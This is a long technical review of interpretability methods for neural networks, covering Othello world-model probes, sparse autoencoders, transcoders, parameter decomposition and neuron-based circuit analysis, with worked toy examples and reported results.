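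The result also seemed to show that the board has a complicated nonlinear form, but the difficulty turned out to lie in the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a follow-up by Neel Nanda and colleagues, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe can read the board in this form. Suppose one activation is +1 for the player's own disc and −1 for the opponent's:

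| Player to move | Disc | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 |
| White | White | +1 |

The average is 0 for both black and white discs, so a linear probe for colour can do no better than a constant guess, although a probe for "mine" or "yours" would be perfect. Nanda and colleagues could then control the predicted moves by adding simple directions to the activations. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also used the players' point of view and intervened in a single layer.

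### One board or many local rules

Some philosophers accept these results as evidence of an internal model of the game. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes the interventions to confirm that the board representation has a causal role, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the research "a compelling affirmative example".

The interventions leave open whether the network has one coherent model of the board. It might instead have learned many local rules, each covering a few tiles in certain situations. For example, one rule might be that a disc on E3 changes colour if the opponent has just played D3 and already holds F3. Enough such rules would produce the right board in most games but might fail in unusual ones.

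Two findings fit this view. Nanda and colleagues found hints that the network may use several circuits to predict legal moves near the end of a game. This would make sense, because few tiles are empty by then and a crude rule based on empty tiles could do fairly well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that a linear probe for the board succeeds even on a network with one layer. Such a network has little room to replay a game move by move, so it probably estimates much of the board more directly from the list of moves.

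Vafa and colleagues proposed tests of coherence in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). A network that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after any two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and it should distinguish lists that lead to different boards. A network trained on championship games did badly on these tests even though it usually produced legal moves, while one trained on random games did well. Li and colleagues' probes showed the same pattern, with an error of 9.4% for championship games and 1.7% for random ones. Experts avoid many legal moves, so their games give a network fewer chances to learn the rules.

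Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that different models learn very similar features. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than earlier work provided. The similarity makes it unlikely that the board representation is peculiar to one architecture. But models trained on the same kind of data may share a structure because the data contain it, and similarity between models doesn't show that any of them uses the structure coherently.

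The two sides partly address different questions. A move in Othello affects only discs in a straight line from it, so a network could build an accurate representation of the board from local rules. The interventions show that later layers use this representation. The coherence tests show how reliably the network builds it, which depends on the training games. Both kinds of evidence suggest that the network trained on random games represents the board fairly accurately and uses that representation to choose moves.

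### Why the verdicts differ

The verdict in each case came from an intervention for which the rival explanations predicted different outputs.

| Case | What the probe found | Intervention that decided the matter | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | The quotient at the token for D | Changing only N or only B in what the output reads there | How the output positions combine N, B and D |
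| Months | A circle of months | Exchanging sums between addition and month questions | How 14 becomes February |
| Othello | The state of every tile | Changing one tile and comparing the predicted moves with the rules | How the network builds the board, and how reliably |

A less specific intervention could have given the wrong answer. Blocking attention to the token for D reduced accuracy to 32%, and a researcher who knew that the quotient was decodable there might have taken the drop as proof that the network uses the quotient. Changing the circle at the word for the month changes Llama's answer, which could suggest that the model adds by moving round the circle. The Othello result would have been less convincing if Li and colleagues had only damaged the board representation and found that the network made more illegal moves.

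The tasks may also help explain why only the Othello networks depend so heavily on the structure the probe found. Whether a move is legal depends on many tiles, and each tile matters to many possible moves, so it is efficient to compute the board once and use it for every prediction. The digit network needs the quotient for only one answer and can compute it at the output, if it computes it at all. Llama had already learned to add ordinary numbers, so a separate method for moving round a circle of months would have helped it little.

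## Sparse dictionaries and whether they describe the activations or the model

In all three cases, the researchers knew in advance what to look for. For most of what a language model does, nobody has a list of candidates. Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to find features without such a list, but they learn from a single layer's activations, so the features they find may show how those activations are distributed without showing how the model computes with them.

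### What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, write the encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder as

f = ReLU(W_e a + b_e)

â = Dᵀf + b_d.

Here a is the activation vector, f lists the strengths of the dictionary items, most of them zero, and â is the rebuilt vector. The rows of D are the items' directions, each of length 1, and b_e and b_d are fitted constants. In their experiments on GPT-2 small, a had 768 numbers and the dictionary started with 46,080 items. Training minimises

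L = ‖a − â‖² + φ Σ|f_i|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active items, weighted by φ. Without this penalty, 46,080 items could rebuild the same vector in endless ways. Researchers hope that if a model builds its activations by adding up a few features at a time, the dictionary made of those features will also give the lowest sum of the two terms.

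Nothing in this formula refers to what later layers read. Models A and B in the parabola example have the same activations for every point on the curve, so they would get the same dictionary, even though only A uses y. The formula also penalizes equally large errors equally, whether they are in a direction that no later layer reads or in one that determines the output.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes an extreme case. In some models, a few very large activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. A dictionary can then account for 99.96% of the total variance and still miss 33% of the variance outside that direction.

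Ablating the items does not solve the problem, because an item can have a large effect on the output and still be an accident of one training run. Many of the items that do the most damage when removed only help to rebuild the dominant direction, which can be divided among items in many equally good ways. When Delisle and Tan trained a second dictionary on the same model, an average of 47 of the 50 most important items had no match in it, compared with about 27 of a random 50. When they took the dominant direction out before training the dictionaries and added it back afterwards, the share of top items with a match in the affected models rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%.

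### Features of the activations and features of the model

Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argue that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Features of the activations compactly describe the distribution of the activations. Features of the model are the quantities its operations use, so a diagram of the computation in terms of them should have few connections. The parabola is a feature of model A's activations, but model A doesn't use it in its computation.

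Even when a model uses a structure, a dictionary may divide it in the wrong places. Suppose the activations lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. A dictionary might cover the curve with 500 items, each active on one short segment. The model might use 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and closely where its answer depends on small differences. The activations alone do not show where small differences affect the answer, so there is no reason to expect the 500 items to match the 100 directions.

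A circle of radius 1 shows how the dictionary's divisions come about. Four items pointing along the positive and negative axes can rebuild every point exactly, but two of them are active almost everywhere. If each item instead points to the middle of its own arc, only one is active at a time, and the error shrinks as the arcs get shorter:

| Dictionary | Items active at once | Average squared error |
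|---|---|---|
| 4 items along the axes | 2 | 0 |
| 4 arcs | 1 | 0.18 |
| 8 arcs | 1 | 0.05 |
| 24 arcs | 1 | 0.006 |

Whether cutting the circle into pieces helps, and how many pieces work best, depends on φ and the size of the dictionary, both of which the researcher chooses. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) finds that autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 items cut a circle into arcs. It warns that a large dictionary may use its items for ever finer arcs and miss rarer features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports the same kind of division for years and days of the week. Each item responds to a limited stretch, neighbouring items overlap, and a researcher can see the shape only by studying the items as a group.

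A dictionary can also merge properties that the model keeps separate. Suppose a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape independently. Suppose too that red, blue, square and circle are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that each object's activation is the sum of two of them. Two dictionaries of four items rebuild every object perfectly:

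| Dictionary | Items active for a red square | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, square, circle | 2 | 2 |
| Red square, blue square, red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary is sparser by either measure, so training should favour it, even though the model never uses "red square" as a unit. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the same problem with an item for "red triangle".

Sparsity sometimes favours separate properties over combinations. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, a dictionary would need 10,000 items to represent every combination but only 200 to represent the colours and shapes separately. If four colours and four shapes were active at once, 16 combinations would be active but only 8 separate properties. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that a well-trained autoencoder would find the separate properties in such cases, but they argue that the model need not use the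 sparser description, because later layers might read the combinations instead.

The last example concerns directions left over from a calculation. An MLP layer can approximate x² for x between 0 and 10 with ten neurons. The neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and so on up to ReLU(x − 9), and the output weights are 1 for the first neuron and 2 for each of the others. When x is 3, the activations are 3, 2, 1 and then zeros, and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The output is exact at whole numbers and close to x² between them.

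Only one direction in this ten-dimensional space affects the output, the one given by the output weights. Changes along nine other independent directions leave the output the same. For example, adding 1 to the second activation and subtracting 1 from the third leaves it at 9. A dictionary trained on the activations has no information about which direction affects the output, and its items might stand for ranges of x and so look interpretable.

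Here a researcher could read the right direction off the output weights. That would be much harder in a layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons, because each neuron would serve about 20 functions. Something similar may already happen in practice. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* reports cases where sparse autoencoders miss the direction that the computation uses because they have split it into several items.

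Bushnaq also questions whether a model must have a single correct dictionary. A model might have directions for 1,000 animals, all inside a space of 50 attributes such as size and furriness. One part of the model looks up facts about elephants by reading the elephant direction, and another handles allergies by reading furriness. An activation can be written as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes, but adding both sums would count everything twice. The allergy circuit has up to 1,000 connections in a dictionary of animals, and the elephant circuit has 50 in a dictionary of attributes. One objection is that an elephant in this model is just a bundle of attributes, so the attributes are the real units. Bushnaq replies that a description in attributes alone would still make the elephant circuit very hard to recognise.

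### Using effects on the output

Researchers can test each dictionary item and keep only those that affect the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that the contexts in which an item is active may not predict the effect of changing it.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example using the question "What is the color of grass?" Two dictionary items related to green were active on the same word of the prompt, had similar activating examples and promoted similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second item was connected mainly to later items for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second item changed the answer to the code for blue.

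They then tested whether such connections help to predict an item's effect. In each of ten groups of three to five similar items, only one item changed the answer to a given prompt, and a language model ranked the candidates. On a scale where 0 means the right item always came first and random ranking gives 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when given only activating examples and 0.381 when also given each item's later connections. Adding the words each item promotes brought the score to 0.355. The connections improved the ranking, but the usual descriptions of dictionary items provide surprisingly little information about what the items do.

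Filtering removes dictionary items that the model doesn't use, but it doesn't correct items that combine or split features differently from the way the model does. For example, if a dictionary has an item for "red square" but the model uses red and square separately, suppressing that item would still change the model's answer about a red square, so the item would pass the test.

Braun and colleagues went further and put the effect on the output into the training objective. They replaced a layer's activations with the rebuilt ones, ran the remaining layers, and minimised

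L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ|f_i|,

where y is the model's original next-token probabilities, ŷ is the new ones, and KL measures how far apart they are. The table compares three dictionaries for GPT-2 small that do similar damage to its predictions.

| What training tries to match | Items active per token | Items in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
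| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers' activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard dictionary needed about two and a half times as many active items as the one trained on the output. Much of what the standard dictionary describes therefore matters little to the model's predictions. This is good evidence for Chughtai and Bushnaq's general claim.

Training on the output can yield rebuilt activations that produce the right output by a route the model does not normally take. With the second dictionary, activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with the first. The third dictionary was designed to prevent this, and it kept later activations about as close to the originals as the standard one did. But training still penalizes every active item in all three dictionaries, which favors merging red and square.

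Another reply is that a dictionary can be informative even if it divides concepts differently from the model. If researchers learn from a dictionary that a model represents red squares and red circles, they know something true about the model, and they can add the effects of the two items to get the effect of red. For monitoring, knowing which concepts are present may matter more than knowing how the model divides them. Chughtai and Bushnaq answer that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which describe the activations without error. If researchers have to study the later computation to assemble the right features from the dictionary, they still have to do the main work themselves.

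They do not regard their argument as decisive. The examples are toy models, and the argument doesn't show how often real dictionaries go wrong or that dictionaries are useless as a first step. It does make a case for methods that take more of the network into account.

### Modelling the computation instead

A transcoder is trained on what a layer does. It receives the input of an MLP layer and has to predict the layer's output through a sparse list of items:

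ŷ = W_out TopK(W_in x + b_in) + b_out.

TopK replaces the penalty on active items by keeping the K largest values and setting the rest to zero. Autoencoders and transcoders can each use either method. Each item now has an input direction, which determines when it is active, and an output direction, which it adds to the prediction. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced the method for tracing circuits through MLPs. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, its transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

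A transcoder still has some of the earlier problems. If a layer only rotates a curve, a transcoder can cut the curve into segments and learn a separate item to rotate each one. It can also fail in a way that an autoencoder cannot, by producing the layer's outputs with a different mechanism from the one the layer uses. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input.

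The layer does this exactly with two neurons per number, since

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Olah trained transcoders on inputs in which most numbers are zero and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. They learned almost exactly these neurons. Then he made one input much more common than chance would. This input, p, has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. With p making up just 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra item,

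p × ReLU(λ p·x − b),

which is active on p and outputs p. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The original layer has nothing of the kind, because it treats p like any other input.

The datapoint feature appears because of sparsity. It handles p alone, while the true mechanism needs three active features. Olah found that datapoint features form when the data repeat a point and training also rewards sparsity, and that the product of these two pressures determines how strongly they form. A datapoint feature would correctly describe the model if the model had memorised p, as language models probably do with some texts. We cannot tell from the transcoder's accuracy on p whether the model memorised it.

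The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. Set λ = 1 and b = 2, and suppose the datapoint feature is the only active item. For the first three numbers:

| Input | Original layer | Datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

In the original layer each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, changing one input changes all three outputs.

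A layer's Jacobian records exactly this kind of dependence. It is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. For the three numbers here, the original layer's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the datapoint feature's has 1 in all nine places. Olah therefore added a penalty to the training loss,

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables, or 6 in this example. Computing whole Jacobians would be far too expensive for a large model, but comparing how the two respond to small random changes in the input gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, though the items for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated from their ideal directions.

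The remedy has limits even in theory. A transcoder can match the layer's Jacobian using items that have large weights but are barely active, because these shape the Jacobian but add little to the sparsity penalty. A perfect match would also be undesirable if, as Olah believes, real layers spread each feature over several neurons that also serve other features. The layers' Jacobians would then contain side effects of this sharing, which a good explanation should leave out. Olah presents the note as preliminary and asks readers to give its claims low confidence.

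The worry applies to real models too. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues report that transcoders broke addition into items for single cases, such as one for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Such a table gives correct answers but misses the periodic structure that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues also found that the Jacobians of larger transcoders seemed to match the layer's less closely. They propose replacing single directions with small linear transformations that switch on and off. These matched the layer's Jacobian better, though some were hard to interpret.

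### Deep circuits that come out shallow

Each item in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The aim is to represent a feature once, even if several layers help to build it. *Circuit Tracing* builds a replacement model by substituting cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs, then traces how their items lead to an answer.

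An explanation found this way directly describes the replacement model. It applies to the original only if the two work alike, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that matching outputs cannot establish this. On a single prompt, the outputs are guaranteed to match because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains, the replacement includes error terms that make up for whatever the transcoders miss. It also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them.

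*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, demonstrates the problem on a small network built by hand. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and reports whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons that detect the differences:

ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1).

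The circuit computes its answer in two steps. Its second layer adds up the intermediate results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but with enough pressure for sparsity it had no active items in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table, in which four first-layer items each responded to one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer at the same time. If we set the first layer's outputs to zero before they reach the second layer, the real network can no longer answer yes, but the transcoder's answer does not depend on those outputs. A separate transcoder for each layer found the correct two-step circuit.

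The training objective encourages the shortcut. A common form of the sparsity penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of an item's outputs. An item that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers is penalized for a length of √2, or about 1.41, whereas two separate items would be penalized for a total length of 2. With TopK, writing to the extra layer adds no penalty.

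Lookup tables grow quickly with the number of inputs, so the shortcut may be less useful in a large model than in one with 16 possible inputs. There is suggestive evidence of it in GPT-2 small, though, where a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active items in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer.

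In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods gave different accounts of how the model recites the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The cross-layer circuit ran almost directly from the input words to "sell", as if the model had memorised the text. The per-layer circuit also contained general items for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering with those items changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The cross-layer circuit had no counterpart to these items, which is fairly good evidence that it left something out, although nobody knows the true circuit. The two sets of transcoders also came from different developers, so differences in training could explain some of the disagreement.

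### Testing the methods on known units

Nobody can check a dictionary for an ordinary language model against the right answer. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small five-layer language model on simple children's stories, and for this model part of the answer is known. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can contribute to the layer's output for a given token. The output is therefore a sum of at most 8 known vectors, which is the kind of structure that sparse dictionaries are supposed to recover. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. A language model predicted their activity from written descriptions with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for the neurons of an ordinary transformer with the same prediction loss.

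The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the third layer's MLP, and a transcoder to predict that output from the MLP's input. Both dictionaries were exactly the right size, with 8,192 items and 8 active at a time. They then compared every neuron's true output vector with the closest vector in each dictionary.

| | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity to the true vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
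| Reconstruction error (share of the output's variation) | 0.010 | 0.038 |

The autoencoder had the easier task because its input was the vector it had to reconstruct. The true vectors would have been a valid solution, but it learned different ones, with an error below 4%. This confirms, in a model trained on real text, that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without finding the units that produced them. The transcoder also had to learn which inputs activate which neurons, and this requirement seems to have ruled out many of the wrong solutions.

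The scores are less impressive in absolute terms. A cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, and 0.465 to about 62°. For comparison, the closest of 8,192 random directions in the same 256-dimensional space would typically score about 0.24. Both methods did better than random directions, but even the better one usually missed the exact vector.

The transcoder may have done better because it has the same form as the layer it was copying. It also did better in every test with dictionaries of 4 or 16 active items and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity. Those results make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out, since all these transcoders still consist of sparse units with one input and one output direction, like the neurons themselves. The test also covers only one layer of a tiny model, so it doesn't show how well transcoders do in ordinary models,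 where far more neurons are active at once and a feature may be spread over many of them.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied ordinary models, using the Jacobian in place of known units. In Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoders and the MLPs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Nearly all of this similarity came from transcoder items that closely copied a single neuron. These items alone matched the whole transcoder's score, while the rest together scored about 0.05.

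The items that copy neurons were also the most reproducible. The largest transcoder had about a million items, but only 22,000 reappeared when the researchers retrained it from a different random start. Nearly half of those 22,000 were copies of neurons. In one common type of transcoder, the other items tended to stay close to their random starting directions, even without a constraint like the one in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

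Some of the other items may still correspond to something in the model. For 76% of a set of two-word phrases, the transcoder had an item that was most active on that phrase, while almost no neurons were most active on one of the phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents the phrases separately or the transcoder picks them out because they are common in text. Items that don't match the Jacobian could also matter when the input changes a lot.

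The copies clearly matter for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked in transcoders for counterparts of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified. Most of the items that write to the subspace for the sum were copies of those neurons, and removing the copies' contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. No other items in that subspace had a strong effect.

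## Methods that start from the weights

A dictionary of activations depends on the text a researcher ran through the model to collect them, but the model's weights stay the same whatever the text. Olah compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs.

The parabola models show why starting from the weights might help. Anyone who can read their weights can tell that only model A uses y, without testing the point (2, 0).

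Weights still reflect patterns in the training text. Word2vec's vectors are weights, for example, and the vectors for the months form a circle, although word2vec doesn't use this circle. In models with more layers, the weights of later layers are more informative because they show which directions those layers could read.

Even a strong connection may do nothing useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study connections that exist only because a model has to fit many features into a residual stream with few dimensions. Suppose one component writes along (1, 0) and a later one reads along (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 0.6, so the weights connect the two components fairly strongly, even if the components are never active on the same text. Anthropic researchers earlier found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5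 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. Researchers therefore need data as well as weights to tell which parts of a network matter.

### Splitting a weight matrix

A layer multiplies an activation vector x by a weight matrix W. Parameter decomposition writes that matrix as a sum of very simple ones,

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Each term, called a subcomponent, measures the position of x along the direction v_c and outputs the vector u_c scaled by that amount. Several subcomponents, possibly in different layers, can form one component.

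Any matrix can be split into components in infinitely many ways, so the method needs conditions for choosing among them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) gives three: the components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

Dan Braun and others had introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, earlier in 2025. It used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered for a given input, kept the k most important, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, the researcher had to choose k in advance, and gradients often predict the effect of removing a component poorly.

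Stochastic parameter decomposition replaces the gradients and k with a trained function that predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input. A value of 0 means that removing any amount of the subcomponent leaves the output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that the network needs all of it. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may be kept, reduced or removed. The training loss is

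L = L_sum + β₁L_output + β₂L_layer + β₃Σ|g|^p,

where the β's set the weight of each term and p is a positive constant.

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| L_sum | Squared differences between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents |
| L_output | Changes in the network's output when every subcomponent is multiplied by its m |
| L_layer | The same changes when this is done to one layer at a time |
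| Σ\|g\|^p | High causal importance |

There is no term for simplicity because each subcomponent reads and writes only one direction.

### Why the removals are random

Suppose a layer outputs its two-dimensional input vector unchanged. A sparse dictionary could divide a circle of such vectors into ever finer arcs. Someone might try to split the weights in the same way, into four subcomponents, each projecting the vector onto one of four directions 45° apart. These add up to twice the original matrix, so a remainder has to subtract one copy of it. The table shows what happens to the input (1, 0), which lies along the first direction.

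| Parts kept | Output |
|---|---|
| All four and the remainder | (1, 0) |
| The first only | (1, 0) |
| The first and second | (1.5, 0.5) |
| All four, without the remainder | (2, 0) |

This split would look excellent if the method always removed all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents together, because one subcomponent is enough for an input along any of the four directions. But random removals also produce the cases in the last two rows, where the output is wrong. Two subcomponents that add up to the original matrix, both marked as needed, avoid this problem.

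Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a small network that squeezes five features into two numbers and then tries to recover them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W has one column per feature, and the network needs a column only when its feature is present, so the correct decomposition has five subcomponents, one per column. The method could use up to 20 subcomponents but used five, which matched the columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and had 99% of their length on average. The attribution-based method found columns that were about 10% too short. When the researchers inserted a layer that passes on the two numbers unchanged, their method found exactly two more subcomponents, while the attribution-based method failed.

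Results on another toy network, which computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, are harder to judge because the researchers did not know how its output matrix should be divided. The older method split this matrix into about 100 parts, one for each function. The new method found 50 subcomponents that are needed together and so form a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of k, but their own method also produces roughly one part per function if β₃ is too high. They can reject that setting because it reproduces the network's output less accurately, but the units found still depend partly on the researcher's choices.

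### A whole language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides removing subcomponents at random, the method searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most. It also adds a penalty for subcomponents that are needed often, because otherwise one subcomponent can combine two unrelated functions that are never needed at the same time.

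The researchers split 24 weight matrices, leaving out the token vectors and output weights. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, about 10,000 were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position.

| Version of the model | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 |
| Unneeded subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 |

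The last figure is worse than it looks, because the original model had already reached a loss of 2.99 after about 9% of its training. The worst-case removals did much more damage. The difference between the two models' predictions (the KL measure used for end-to-end dictionaries) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for such removals and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be undesirable, but without it, a subcomponent marked as unneeded is unneeded only under most removals.

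More encouragingly, the number of subcomponents in use hardly depends on how many are available. When the researchers varied the total from half to four times its original size, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of items in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. A count that barely changes with the researchers' settings is more likely to reflect the model.

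The method also separates a subcomponent's activation, which measures how strongly it responds to its input, from its causal importance, which measures whether the output depends on it. Dictionary studies tend to merge these quantities, which can differ because later layers may cancel a strong response.

A subcomponent can also span several attention heads. In the model's second attention layer, one head attends mostly to the previous token, and so do several others. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a pair of subcomponents that spans those heads, one in the query weights and one in the key weights. Of the query subcomponents they ablated, only the one in this pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens when removed.

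The largest model studied this way by late 2026 seems to have been Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, though researchers split only one of its matrices. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split that matrix by training the components to reproduce its own output instead of the model's final output, and by tying each component to a feature of the activations. In a test on one matrix of Gemma 2 2B, a language model had to pick out the one example in five that did not activate a component. It succeeded 62% of the time with their components and 20% of the time, the chance rate, with components from the method of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

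But matching a matrix's output, like training a sparse autoencoder, treats all errors alike, whether or not they affect later layers. Cao and colleagues also drop the removal tests and the requirement that the components add up to the original weights, because these had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. The result is close to a transcoder, which they describe as a special case of their method.

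### Importance depends on the text

Although the weights are fixed, researchers still judge which parts of them are needed on chosen inputs. Suppose again that a layer passes on two numbers, x and y, unchanged, and that x and y happen to be equal throughout the text. Two of the possible splits are:

| Split | Output for (3, 3) | Output for (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| One part for x, one for y | (3, 0) + (0, 3) | (2, 0) + (0, 0) |
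| One part for the average, one for the difference | (3, 3) + (0, 0) | (1, 1) + (1, −1) |

Both splits add up to the original matrix. On this text, the first always needs two parts and the second needs only one, so training favours the second. A researcher would conclude that the layer treats x and y as a unit and that the other part is unused. However, that part is essential on text where x and y vary separately. Requiring the parts to add up to the original matrix keeps it in the decomposition, but a function that has learned to predict importance only from the first kind of text may still mark it as unneeded.

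Searching for damaging removals does not solve this problem, because the search varies the removals but not the inputs. In the 67-million-parameter model, an exact split of one 768-by-768 query matrix could take up to 768 subcomponents, but only 15 were in use. The rest may be left over from training, or the model may need some of it for text that was rare or absent in the sample.

Cao and colleagues accept this dependence on data. They argue that the weights alone do not determine which parts a model uses, so the activations are also needed to identify them.

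### The return to neurons

A model's own neurons are also units defined by the weights, and finding them requires no training. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Researchers had largely abandoned neurons because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, but in 2026 several groups argued that abandoning them was a mistake. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons to trace circuits.

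Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* makes the broadest claim. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

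The essay argues partly from a well-known example in an image classifier, where a car feature seemed to be spread over unrelated dog neurons. Researchers took this to mean that the network was storing the feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata, who helped find the example, now says that no later neuron uses that combination. On this account, researchers mistook a pattern in the activations for part of the computation.

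The result may not hold for every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, neurons give less complete and less interpretable explanations than the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata blames architectural problems for similar difficulties in another early classifier.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim in more detail on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model has many small MLPs, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the prediction loss by just 2.9%.

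Whether other models are as sparse depends on whether one measures the share of neurons needed per token or their number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore need a smaller share of its neurons and still be harder to explain in full.

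### Whether a neuron does what its label says

A label usually describes the text that activates a neuron. The neuron's effect depends on the vector it writes and on what later layers do with that vector, so even an accurate label can be a poor guide to the neuron's function.

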